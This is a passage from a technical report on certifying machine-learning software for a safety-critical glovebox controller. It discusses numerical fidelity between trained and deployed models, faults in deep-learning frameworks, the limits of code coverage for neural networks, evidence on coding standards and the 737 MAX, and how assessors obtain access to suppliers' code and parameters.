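This just meets the limit. However, two cores that share memory slow each other down. If the designers add 10% to every calculation to allow for this, the path takes 10.8 ms and the controller misses its deadline. One remedy that Aït-Aïssa and colleagues use is to run the first layer on both cores, which removes the first transfer. The total is then 2.2 + 5.5 + 1 + 1.1 = 9.8 ms, which meets the deadline.

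The 10% in this example is a guess, and the real work has the same weakness, because Aït-Aïssa and colleagues did not study interference between cores and used a margin to represent it. They also assume that data only flow forwards through the network, and the processor's memory limits the size of the model. They recommend the method for small and medium-sized networks, because aviation is not yet ready to install the specialised accelerators that larger ones need. A glovebox supplier who wants a large neural network to process camera images would therefore have to give up much of this evidence or choose a smaller network.

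### Numerical differences between the trained and the deployed model

Data scientists usually test the model inside the training framework, on a different computer from the one in the plant. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −10⁸. A deployed network adds thousands of terms, probably in a different order from the training framework.

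*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), by Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, distinguishes four levels of detail for describing a model. The loosest gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number format and what happens when a value is too large for it, and the third fixes the order of every elementary operation. The strictest also specifies how the processor and compiler carry out each operation, which means the deployed model can match the trained one bit for bit. Reaching that level takes a lot of work and ties the developers to one version of the training framework.

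Their alternative is an error budget. Let f be the correct answer, f₁ the trained model and f₂ the deployed model. For any input,

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

If the glovebox force is allowed to be wrong by at most 5 newtons, and the trained model's largest error in testing was 4.6 newtons, the deployed model may differ from the trained one by up to 0.4 newtons. Valot and colleagues worked out similar margins for averages and other common measures of accuracy. The engineers who install the model then need only compare the deployed model's outputs with the trained one's, and can do so without knowing the correct answers.

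They tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 test samples. The tightest accuracy requirement allowed a difference of 0.008 between the trained and deployed outputs. On an embedded processor with 32-bit arithmetic, the largest observed difference was 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of that limit. One common 16-bit format also passed, with a largest difference of 0.003, but another with fewer digits of precision reached 0.02 and failed. Whole-number formats passed at 16 and 14 bits and failed at 12 and 10.

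Rounding seems to be a small problem for a network of this kind at full precision. But the evidence comes from sampled inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the limit to future research. They also compiled the code without optimisation. Another supplier might need optimisation to meet a real-time deadline, and would then have to repeat the comparison on the program it installs.

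Converting between formats caused them more trouble. They used ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models between frameworks, and always had to alter the exported model before a code generator would accept it. Neither of the two open-source generators supported the type of layer in the weight estimator, so they designed that model by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software. ONNX also omits important details of some operations and does not define what should happen when a result is outside the number format's range. The format also keeps changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of its operator set by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. An assessor who accepts "the model in ONNX format" as a specification should at least record the version.

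A working group called SONNX is writing a safety profile for ONNX with formal definitions of the operations, which should give developers of code generators an exact specification to implement. But *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) points out that the practical value of such a profile depends on qualified code generators and qualified tools for importing and exporting models. The estimator's developers kept to standard ONNX. The EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated, has worked on the wider problem of running deep learning in safety-related systems, with examples from cars, trains and space.

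According to Valot and colleagues, the European aviation regulator's guidance and the draft ED-324 cover only the less critical failure conditions, so even a model that fully met them would have no accepted way to be approved for the most critical functions in an aircraft.

### The training framework as a tool

A training framework belongs in class T3 because its output, θ, goes directly into the running system. *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* similarly concludes that Keras, a popular framework, would need qualification before use in a functional safety setting.

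The harder question is what qualification could show. A compiler has a clear task, which is to produce a program that does what the source code specifies. The documentation of a training framework describes operations, such as multiplying matrices and finding the gradient, which shows how the total error changes as each parameter changes. Developers can check those. Suppose the error for a single parameter is E(θ) = (2θ − 3)² and the framework reports a gradient of −4 at θ = 1. Moving the parameter by 0.1 each way gives

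(E(1.1) − E(0.9)) / 0.2 = (0.64 − 1.44) / 0.2 = −4,

which agrees. Hundreds of such checks would be good evidence that the framework calculates gradients correctly. None of them would show that the final θ is suitable for a glovebox, because the documentation does not specify what θ should be.

Some training faults barely affect the usual test results, so a supplier cannot dismiss the framework's quality on the grounds that the developers will test θ anyway. The standard allows developers to control the faults of an unqualified software tool through such tests, but that is enough only if the tests can justify θ on their own. Suppose that the training code reads 10,050 images in groups of 100, always in the same order, and drops the incomplete last group. If those 50 images are the only ones in which a tool hides the wall, the model learns nothing about such cases, yet its average error on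 ordinary images may not change. A code review or a count of the images used would find this fault with less work than testing the model.

Configuration management is also harder for training. The 61508 Association expects developers to be able to rebuild any earlier version of the software. A developer who reruns the training with the same data may not get the same θ, because the starting values are often random and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. It therefore makes sense to store the approved θ itself, together with the data, the settings and the exact versions of all the software that produced it. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, similarly extends configuration control to third-party libraries, open-source code and AI tools.

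### Faults in deep-learning frameworks

There is evidence to support the concern about frameworks. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues studied the compiler that speeds up models written in PyTorch, a widely used framework. They looked for faults that make a compiled model give wrong outputs without a crash, an exception or a warning. Of 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over the year to April 2025, 57 were such faults.

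The researchers then examined 116 confirmed cases from a two-year period. The most common type, about a fifth of the cases, involved operations that overwrite data in place. Two variables can refer to the same area of memory, and if the compiler fails to account for this, a change to one silently corrupts the other. Other faults appeared only with extreme values, or when a program compiled the same model again after its internal state had changed. In one case, a compiler fault prevented a large language model from training properly.

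Existing test tools missed most of these faults. Li and colleagues ran five of the best tools, which together found 33.8% of the faults in their benchmark. They then built a tool that used the patterns from the study, and it found 23 new faults, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

These figures are not failure rates, because they come from public reports on a very widely used and fast-changing product, and a component with more users will have more reports. A careful supplier would not put the PyTorch compiler in a glovebox, but it may well have been used to produce θ. The compilers more usual in embedded systems work on a model whose structure is fixed in advance, but they have silent faults too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 151 of 575 faults in such compilers led to wrong outputs.

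Silent faults are difficult to catch because the tester needs to know the right answer. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) considers a universal check infeasible, since the correct result depends on the operation, the data and the context. For a particular network, a supplier can run the same inputs through two implementations, such as the training framework and the generated C code, and investigate any difference larger than rounding would explain. This works well for faults in one of the two but misses mistakes that both share, which is a reason to choose implementations by different teams. Training on many computers at once adds further sources of error, and *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) classified the faults in such systems into 34 symptoms and 28 root causes.

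### The platform

The supplier may be able to follow Route 1S by buying an operating system that another company developed to IEC 61508, with a certificate and a safety manual. The standard also has guidance on keeping programs apart on one computer, so that a display program cannot overwrite the controller's memory or take its processor time.

Numerical libraries and drivers for graphics processors are more of a problem. Proven in use is hard to argue for them, even though many have millions of users, because their suppliers often release new versions, and each version is different software with its own shorter record. Users of an ordinary AI product may also not notice a slightly wrong output, let alone report it, so the record is weak evidence that the software has no silent faults. Route 3S would require the design documents and source code, which the owner of a closed library may refuse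 to provide.

The best solution is usually to depend on less platform software. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran their generated code directly on the processor, without an operating system. This left only the C compiler, the hardware and supporting code small enough for an assessor to review in full. For a network that fits on such a processor, this approach is much more convincing than a statistical argument about a large library, and makes timing easier to analyse.

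### Full coverage with a wrong parameter

Even if the supplier has done all this and the test report shows complete structural coverage, that result is much less useful for a neural network than for most programs, as the example of a very small network shows.

Two arms share a rail, at positions x₁ and x₂, and the network calculates the distance between them:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

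y = h₁ + h₂

Only one of h₁ and h₂ can be greater than zero, so y is always the distance. The inference code needs one loop and one sign test:

```
y = 0
for i = 1 to 2
    s = W[i,1] * x1 + W[i,2] * x2
    if s > 0 then h = s else h = 0
    y = y + v[i] * h
```

The trained parameters are W, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and v, which is (1, 1). The tester tries the input (1, 0) and expects 1. On the first pass s is 1, so the sign test is true. On the second pass s is −1, so the sign test is false. The output is 1, as expected, and this single test case has executed every statement and both outcomes of the sign test. Because the sign test contains only one condition, the test case also achieves MC/DC, the strictest coverage in the table of techniques.

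Suppose training had set the last weight, v[2], to −1 instead of 1. The network would then calculate y = h₁ − h₂ with exactly the same code.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | y with v[2] = 1 | y with v[2] = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The test still passes and coverage is still complete, but the network now gives a distance of −1 for the input (0, 1). The test would pass whatever the value of v[2], because it multiplies that weight by zero.

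A programmer writing the same function by hand would probably use two branches, one returning x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and the other returning x₂ − x₁. The input (1, 0) executes only the first branch, so the tester would have to add an input such as (0, 1) to complete the coverage, and that test would expose a wrong sign in the second branch. Coverage is useful for conventional code because the programmer's decisions appear as branches. In the network, the difference between the two cases is in the numbers, and the same loop processes all of them. A network with a million parameters can use much the same loop, and one camera image may be enough to cover it.

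Nobody should rely on coverage alone. For this network, whose requirement fits in one line, tests based on the requirement would include a case with x₂ greater than x₁. For a camera network, nobody can list all the cases from which such tests would come. Researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of branches, but these measures concern the parameters rather than the code.

### How many techniques carry over to the model

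In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki tried to count how many techniques besides coverage would work on a learned model. They reviewed the 75 software techniques in the car standard as it then stood. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only for individual components and would write the connections between them conventionally, which left 34 techniques that apply to single components.

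About 40% of the 34 techniques did not apply. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no meaning for a list of weights. Some techniques would work if adapted, such as a walk-through, in which reviewers go through a component step by step. Others applied unchanged, mostly because they treat the component as a closed box, as when testers try values at the limits of the permitted range. Testers could also inject faults by breaking connections in the network. The highly recommended techniques that applied unchanged were mostly for the lower integrity levels, where safety depends less on the component.

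A year later, two of the three researchers, Salay and Czarnecki, extended the work in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). They counted 83 methods and asked what happens when a component has no full specification, or when nobody can interpret its internal workings. They weighted highly recommended methods twice as heavily as recommended ones.

| Condition | Share of verification methods that still apply | Share of testing methods that still apply |
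|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

A camera network usually has neither a full specification nor an interpretable structure, and the table does not cover that combination. A method that fails under either condition alone should also fail when both hold, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would remain. In contrast, the developers of the 41-parameter network for clear space can state what its output should be, so almost all the testing methods still apply.

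These percentages are old, and they rest on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as applicable. They also measure how many methods engineers can use, not how many faults those methods would find. For example, engineers can do boundary testing on a neural network that processes camera images, but the brightest and darkest permitted images are unlikely to be the ones that cause failures. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, such as making an implementation clearer to reviewers, so that developers could find an equivalent for a learned model.

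*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) raises the same doubts as Adelard about process evidence for learned models, and recommends extending formal methods beyond system design to the origin and history of the data. For the glovebox, this means the supplier should apply the full set of coding techniques to the four-line loop and the code around it, and put most of the remaining effort into the numbers that the loop reads.

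## What compliance with a coding standard predicts

A certificate for the inference code or the training code is process evidence, and the assessor has to decide how much it lowers the chance of a dangerous failure. IEC 61508 suggests a two-step inference, first that developers who apply the techniques for a given SIL will leave few systematic faults in the software, and second that software with so few faults will fail rarely enough to stay within the probability band for that SIL. Researchers have tested parts of the first step on conventional code, but there seems to be no published test of the second.

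A great deal depends on this inference because engineers show that software is fit for use mainly by appealing to standards, as Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observed in *Software Safety Arguments*. For example, according to the certification company exida, IEC 61508 recommends plain C at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but highly recommends C at all four levels if developers add a restricted subset, a coding standard and static analysis tools.

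Two products can both comply with MISRA C even though their developers followed noticeably different rules. This is because the rules for claiming compliance (MISRA, 2020) provide for documented deviations, changes to a guideline's category, and code adopted from elsewhere. An assessor should therefore ask for the supplier's summary of compliance with each guideline and for the deviation records.

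### From few faults to a failure rate

IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures, but dangerous software failures still count towards the numerical target for the safety function. An article in the newsletter of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) calculates how few faults the targets would allow.

The figures are consistent with a simple worst-case argument. Suppose that the software runs for T hours and its developers correct every fault that shows itself. A fault that causes r failures per hour stays hidden for that long with probability e^(−rT), so on average it adds r × e^(−rT) to the failure rate that remains. This product is largest when r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). If the software started with N dangerous faults on average, its remaining failure rate λ is therefore limited by

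λ ≤ N / (eT).

With T = 10,000 hours and the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, N is 10⁻⁵ × 2.718 × 10⁴ = 0.27. An average of 0.27 faults means at least a 73% chance that there are none.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Average number of dangerous faults | Chance of no dangerous fault | Factor needed from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% | 2.7 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% | 36 |
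| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.7% | 370 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% | 3,700 |

The last column, which is not from the newsletter, shows how strong the evidence from a certificate would have to be. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a product has no dangerous faults. A certificate multiplies those odds by a factor equal to how many times more likely a fault-free product is to earn it than a faulty one. If 90% of fault-free products pass and 30% of faulty ones do, the factor is 3, and the probability rises from 50% to 75%, just enough for SIL 1. For SIL 3, certifiers would have to pass no more than about one in 370 faulty products, even if they passed every fault-free one.

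The model is conservative because software with a dangerous fault can still meet the target if the fault very rarely causes a failure. An assessor may also have good reason to start with better than even odds. But the published studies don't come close to supporting a factor in the hundreds.

### Coding rules and recorded faults

The most direct evidence on coding rules comes from two studies of television software at the chip maker NXP. Neither of the projects studied had used a coding standard, so their code still contained violations that a team following one would have removed.

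In the first study, *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008), Boogerd and Moonen examined about 91,000 lines of C from the driver for a plug-in television receiver. They ran a checking tool over 214 versions of the software to find violations of the 2004 edition of MISRA C, and followed each violation from version to version. They counted a violation as a hit if a developer later changed or deleted its line to repair a recorded fault.

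Repairs touched about 17% of all the lines in the project's history, so a line marked at random would have about a 17% chance of being a repaired one. The tool found violations of 72 of the 141 rules. Nine of those 72 rules predicted repaired lines significantly better than chance by Boogerd and Moonen's test, and for 29 others, no violation was on a repaired line.

Even among the nine rules, four had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one repaired line 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²), so these results are weak evidence that the four rules find faults.

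The second study, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009), covered about 40 releases of a larger and more mature component. Releases with more violations per line did not have more faults per line. One rule accounted for 83% of all violations. Of the 88 rules with any violations, ten were significant predictors of which lines were faulty.

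Most of those ten rules had not done well in the first study. Boogerd and Moonen counted one rule on both lists, although their tables appear to show two. Random lists of nine and ten rules, drawn from the same 88, would share about one (9 × 10 / 88). The lists overlapped this little even though the two projects came from the same company and the same years, so there is little reason to expect the same rules to matter in a glovebox.

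Boogerd and Moonen also warned that full compliance could make software worse, because any edit can introduce a new fault. They cited Adams's earlier estimate of a 15% risk for each correction. If 100 violations of a rule mark five real faults, correcting all 100 removes five faults and adds about 15. At that rate, enforcing 61 of the 72 rules in the first project would have added more faults than it removed.

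The 15% is probably too high for small stylistic edits. The argument also applies only to cleaning up old code, because a team that follows the rules from the start has few violations to correct later. *The MISRA C Coding Standard* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2019) defends the rules as a way to prevent errors rather than to find bugs. The NXP studies cannot test this defence, because neither included a team that followed the rules. The studies also missed some hits, because many repairs add a forgotten check without changing the line with the violation.

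Some of the rules do address real faults. Three of the ten successful rules in the second study concern conversions between types of number, and an architect on the project suspected that violations of these rules were linked to known faults. Suppose that a programmer working on a glovebox controller stores a force of 40,000 millinewtons in a signed 16-bit variable, which can hold nothing above 32,767. On most processors the value becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, and the controls push the operator's hand towards the wall. A checking tool can catch this kind of mistake before the program runs.

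### Certification levels and aircraft software

If the more demanding levels of a standard make software safer, software developed to those levels should contain fewer faults. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked how much evidence there is that risk actually varies with level, and questioned some of the assumptions behind the levels.

The aviation standard DO-178B, since replaced by DO-178C, had a Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic and a Level B for the next most serious case. The main difference in testing was that only Level A required modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). German and Mooney (2001), in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, drew on the UK Ministry of Defence's analysis of military aircraft software, including that of the C-130J transport. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such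 as engines, brakes and fuel.

The analysts found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B, but they found large differences between programming languages. Programs in Ada averaged 25 anomalies per thousand lines, and the worst program in C had 500. Programs in SPARK, a subset of Ada that lets tools prove properties of the code, averaged four. Only about 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety.

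Daniels (2019), who worked on the analysis, disputes this apparently strong evidence against the levels. He wrote in *Thorough Test Suite?* that time pressure had forced his team to analyse the C-130J code before its developers had tested it. Most of the software had not yet been through the full DO-178B process, so in his view the results show nothing about whether the process works. He analysed the worst C program himself and found that its design did not match its requirements and its code did not match its design.

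Accounts of the programme differ, and some place the analysis after the aircraft's certification. An assessor should therefore give the comparison little weight either way. Even if the software had been through the full process, comparing Levels A and B would show only whether the extra work at Level A removed more anomalies, not how the same programs would have turned out without DO-178B. The language figures have a similar weakness, because different teams wrote the programs for different purposes.

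### Testing a whole standard

Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, complained that many standards recommend or require techniques that nobody has shown to be effective. Whether such techniques work was still an open question sixteen years later, when Graydon and Holloway of NASA organised a workshop on how to answer it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they argue that anyone who accepts software because it complies with an untested standard is running an experiment. Nobody will learn much from that experiment unless someone also collects the right data.

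Whether a coding standard works is hard to study, first because it could work in several ways. It might limit uncertainty about how the software will behave, prevent particular mistakes that have caused accidents before, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the power to insist on a better design. A study that confirmed one of these hypotheses might not support the others.

Researchers must also choose what to study. They can examine the text of a standard, but companies interpret the same text differently. They can study software from companies that applied the standard, but those companies may not release their fault records. Or they can study one combination of methods, such as SPARK with MC/DC testing, but this would not show whether the standard or the certifier added anything.

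Accident records are too sparse to show what compliance predicts. At the highest dangerous failure rate SIL 3 allows, ten gloveboxes running continuously would have one dangerous failure about every 114 years on average, so a plant could use badly substandard software for decades without its accident record showing a problem. Controlled experiments are more practical for studying single techniques. For example, researchers can plant known faults in a program and count how many the reviewers find. But a technique's effect may depend on the others used with it, and professional developers are hard to recruit for long experiments.

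More recent work has not filled the gap. Osborne (2024), in *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, concluded that past attempts at improvement seem largely ineffective and suggested that they may not address the real obstacles.

### The case for the standards

The strongest evidence that compliance improves safety is aviation's excellent safety record. Complex software has also prevented accidents, for example by warning pilots who are about to fly into the ground. Decades of reviews, traceability and testing probably contributed something to this.

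It is hard to tell how much the standards contributed to safety. Graydon and Holloway point out that careful developers may cause both the compliance and the safety, and several people at their workshop thought the best teams would keep building safe software without the standards. The safety record also comes mostly from older kinds of system. Graydon and Holloway mention greater autonomy as one change that might make a standard less effective than it was.

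Process can also remove specific faults, as with the number conversions at NXP. Configuration management is an even clearer case, because test results are worth little if nobody knows which version of the software they apply to. Each required activity may catch faults that the others missed, so it is reasonable to believe that several together improve software, although nobody can quantify the improvement.

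Other defenders reject the demand for a failure rate. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor dispute that software fails at random and that engineers can predict its failure rate as they would for hardware. They note that IEC 61508 accepts such statistical methods, while DO-178C does not. On this view, critics who ask for a failure rate misunderstand the purpose of a standard, which is to give people justified confidence that the software meets its requirements.

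This defence is coherent, although software still has a failure probability because its inputs vary by chance. But an assessor who accepts the defence cannot then treat "SIL 3 software" in a calculation as having fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The certificate does not establish that rate. Engineers assume it by convention, and this practice may be safe enough for small conventional programs.

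### The Boeing 737 MAX

Confidence that software meets its requirements is of limited use if the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was unusually high. The function moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the main wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS could also move the stabiliser again after the pilots had corrected its first movement. On both flights, the sensor in use gave a false reading.

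MCAS responded to the false reading as its designers had specified, and the investigators did not trace the nose-down commands to a coding error. Indonesia's investigators pointed to the reliance on a single sensor and to assumptions about how pilots would react, which had been consistent with industry guidance but turned out to be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots reacted to an unintended MCAS movement, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that would cause one. The test pilots therefore did not face the several simultaneous warnings that the accident crews faced.

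A smaller fault, in the display software, was of a kind that checking software against its requirements should catch. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to alert the pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software gave this alert only on aircraft with an optional indicator, so most airlines did not have the alert.

The main fault, however, lay outside what software certification examines. Graydon and Holloway explain that developers under DO-178C take their requirements from an earlier safety analysis of the whole system, and then show that the software meets them. The standard does not cover that analysis. The software level also depends on the analysis, because engineers set the level by how serious they expect a failure to be. If they underestimate the pilots' difficulty in handling a failure, they may set the level too low. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that mistakes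 in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in implementation.

The glovebox could fail in the same way without any machine learning. If its designers assumed that an operator would let go of the controls within a second of an alarm, programmers could implement that assumption correctly and the arm could still hit the wall.

### What changes for a learned model

A certificate of compliance is as informative about the inference code and the training code as about any other conventional software, but for the trained parameters, the reasoning from compliance fails at its first step. In the NXP studies, violations and repairs both had locations in the code, so Boogerd and Moonen could check whether one predicted the other. Researchers can't do the same with the history of the parameters θ, because no coding rule forbids the value 0.37 for a particular weight, and developers who retrain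 the model to correct a failure may change every weight at once.

Suppose a supplier uses the same certified code to train two glovebox models, one on images that include many in which a tool hides the wall, and the other on images that include none. The second model is much more likely to let the arm hit the wall, but the training code for both has the same certificate. Because the certificate is equally likely for the good model and the bad one, it multiplies the assessor's odds that a model is good by 1, leaving them unchanged.

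In practice the factor may be slightly higher, because a company that is careful with its code is probably careful with its data too. This is the earlier argument about competent developers, which supports some trust in the supplier but not a SIL for the model.

The lesson of the 737 MAX is also harder to apply to a learned model. A reviewer could have read in MCAS's written design that it used one sensor, and asked what would happen if that sensor failed. In a learned model, the equivalent assumption may be a pattern in the training images that nobody noticed. For example, if the wall is always well lit in those images, the model may depend on good lighting although no document mentions it. Coding standards already leave mistakes in requirements largely to other people, and more of the dangerous mistakes in a learned model are likely to be of that kind.

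Development processes are easier to test experimentally in machine learning than in conventional programming. Researchers can train 100 small models, half of them with a particular rule for reviewing the data and half without it, and compare how often the two groups fail on the same new inputs. It would be hard to get 100 teams of programmers to write the same controller. If the models trained under the rule failed much less often, the rule would have better experimental support than most of the techniques in IEC 61508. The assessor would still have to examine the model the supplier intends to install, because a rule that helps on average can leave a dangerous failure in a particular model.

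## Getting access when the supplier withholds the code

An assessor can examine the model a supplier intends to install only if the supplier allows it. Many suppliers are reluctant because the code, parameters and training data may account for most of the product's value, and anyone who obtains the parameter file can copy it in minutes. How much the assessor can check then depends on the contract, on the law in some countries, and on how far external testing can replace inspection.

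### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access using terms partly borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. White-box access is full access to the model, including its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developers built and tested the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

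The table applies these levels to the glovebox. It groups the inference code with the parameters because an assessor needs both to run the model. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the assessor has | Checks that become possible | Checks that remain impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Running chosen or random test cases; estimating how often the system fails; hiding the wall or dimming the light to see whether the force changes | Analysing the code; calculating exactly how each pixel affects the force; separating the model from a filter or guard inside the product |
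| Outputs with confidence scores | Finding correct answers that were nearly wrong; using the scores to search for failures; checking whether errors coincide with low scores | Analysing the code; finding out inside the model why a score is high or low |
| Trained parameters and inference code | Static analysis of the inference code; exact calculation of how the output responds to each pixel; proofs about small networks; confirming which version is installed | Checking whether the test images were also used in training; finding situations that the training data omit; reviewing the training code |
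| Training code, data and development records as well | Searching the data for missing or mislabelled cases; repeating the training; checking how the supplier dealt with earlier failures | Tracing a written requirement to particular parameters; proving that a large camera network is safe for every possible image |

A supplier may offer these things in a different order, for instance by handing over development records while keeping the parameters secret. The records can still be useful, because a reviewer can find a fault such as the dropped batch of training images without seeing the parameters.

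Confidence scores are only limited evidence that a model's answers are correct. The model calculates the score from the same parameters as the answer, so it can be wrong with a score of 0.99. But the scores do show whether a model passes a test comfortably or only just passes.

A black-box tester's difficulty in separating the parts of a product matters a good deal for the safety case. Suppose that the model commands a dangerously weak force on one demand in 100, and that a guard inside the product catches 99% of these errors. The tester sees a failure rate of

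0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

A model that failed once in 1,000 demands, with a guard that caught only 90% of the errors, would give the same figure (0.001 × 0.1). The assessor would want to know which of the two products the supplier is offering. If the supplier later retrained the model and made it worse, the second product's guard would let through ten times as many of the model's errors as the first product's guard would.

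### How UK nuclear assessors handle bought-in instruments

Nuclear operators have dealt with suppliers that withhold information for years because they buy smart devices, which are instruments, such as pressure sensors, that contain a microprocessor and perform a limited function. The user can configure that function slightly but not change it. Manufacturers generally develop these devices for ordinary industry rather than to nuclear standards, and ONR recognises that much of the evidence an assessor needs is in the manufacturer's commercially sensitive intellectual property.

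The operator is still expected to get access to the code. In *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, a presentation for ONR, Parkes (2022) explained that the operator's assessors should have access to the evidence, which often requires commercial and non-disclosure agreements.

UK operators use EMPHASIS, a questionnaire from the nuclear industry's joint research programme, to assess how the manufacturer developed a device. Its questions follow IEC 61508 and depend on the SIL the operator needs. The manufacturer answers them and provides evidence. The assessors then follow up the answers, often at the manufacturer's premises, where they can read documents and code that the manufacturer keeps on site.

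ONR's response to gaps in this evidence depends on their importance. If a manufacturer has no formal staff development programme, for example, the assessors may accept CVs and qualifications as mitigation. If the design documents do not show how one phase of development led to the next, the manufacturer may have to improve them, provided a sound design already existed. If an operator uses static analysis to compensate for a gap, the independent checkers should run a suitably different check, such as using another tool on the same code.

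ONR also gives an example of how the independent checks might vary with safety class. Class 1 is the most important to safety, and the example links Classes 1, 2 and 3 to SIL 3, 2 and 1. Suitable measures at Classes 1 and 2 include static analysis and dynamic analysis, in which a tool records what happens inside the program as it runs. If an operator has made all reasonably practicable attempts to get the source code for a Class 2 device and failed, statistical testing may be an appropriate alternative, with a justification. At Class 3, an operator may be able to justify a device without its source code by doing a wider range of other checks. ONR describes no such alternative for Class 1, where it already lists statistical testing in addition to code analysis.

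A certificate from an accredited test house can support the case for a low-integrity device. Parkes expects the operator to examine the evidence behind the certificate and to decide whether it applies to the proposed use.

Assessors without source code can sometimes analyse the binary, the machine instructions stored in the device. A tool can reconstruct much of the program's structure from these instructions and check, for example, whether the program could run out of memory. The result is hard to read because the compiler has usually removed the names and comments the programmers wrote. The manufacturer may also have locked the memory or forbidden the analysis in the licence. ONR's example measures do not include binary analysis, but ONR allows other techniques and expects an especially full demonstration that a new one works.

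One advantage of binary analysis over reading source code is that it examines the program the plant will actually run. Before the Sizewell B reactor started up in 1995, engineers compared the contents of the memory chips in its protection system with the source code, to check that the compiler had not introduced errors.

### What carries over to a learned model

The agreements and site visits can stay almost the same for machine-learning software, although assessors have more to ask for. A questionnaire based on IEC 61508 also suits the inference code, the training code and the platform. It will probably include few questions about the trained parameters, so assessors will need to write their own about the data and the training.

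Binary analysis of the inference code may be easier than usual because the program is short and regular. The parameters are typically stored together in memory, and an assessor who can copy them can confirm that the device contains the approved version. But interpreting the parameters requires quite different methods.

Compensating tests carry over least well. ONR's approach takes advantage of the fact that smart devices do relatively little. A sensor that reads pressure as a 12-bit number has only 4,096 possible readings, and a tester could try them all, although the order and timing of the readings would still matter. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, has

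256^10,000 ≈ 10^24,082

possible values. Almost all of these would look like noise and would never occur in a glovebox, but even the realistic ones are far too many to test.

Assessors sometimes approve a smart device once for several uses and then check each use for anything unusual. This is riskier with a learned model, because a new camera position or a different kind of tool may produce inputs unlike the model's training data, even though the product has not changed.

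Even a willing machine-learning supplier may be unable to give access. Developers often start from a model that another company has trained and adjust it with their own data. The glovebox supplier could then hand over the final parameters and its own images, but not the data used to train the original model. An operator should find out before buying whether this is the case.

Casper and colleagues describe ways for suppliers who fear leaks to let an auditor work with a model without taking a copy. The supplier can keep the parameters on its own computers and let the auditor run analyses remotely. It can also give the auditor a mock model and dataset for developing tests, then run those tests on the real ones. The supplier must be careful about which intermediate results it releases. If an auditor sees that a value of 2 entered a connection and 0.6 came out, they can calculate the connection's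 weight as 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, and enough such pairs would reveal the whole model.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the supplier's site. Casper and colleagues compare this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. A secure room seems the better choice for the glovebox because assessors can follow up an unexpected result without negotiating each new analysis.

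### Legal rights to code and parameters in the EU

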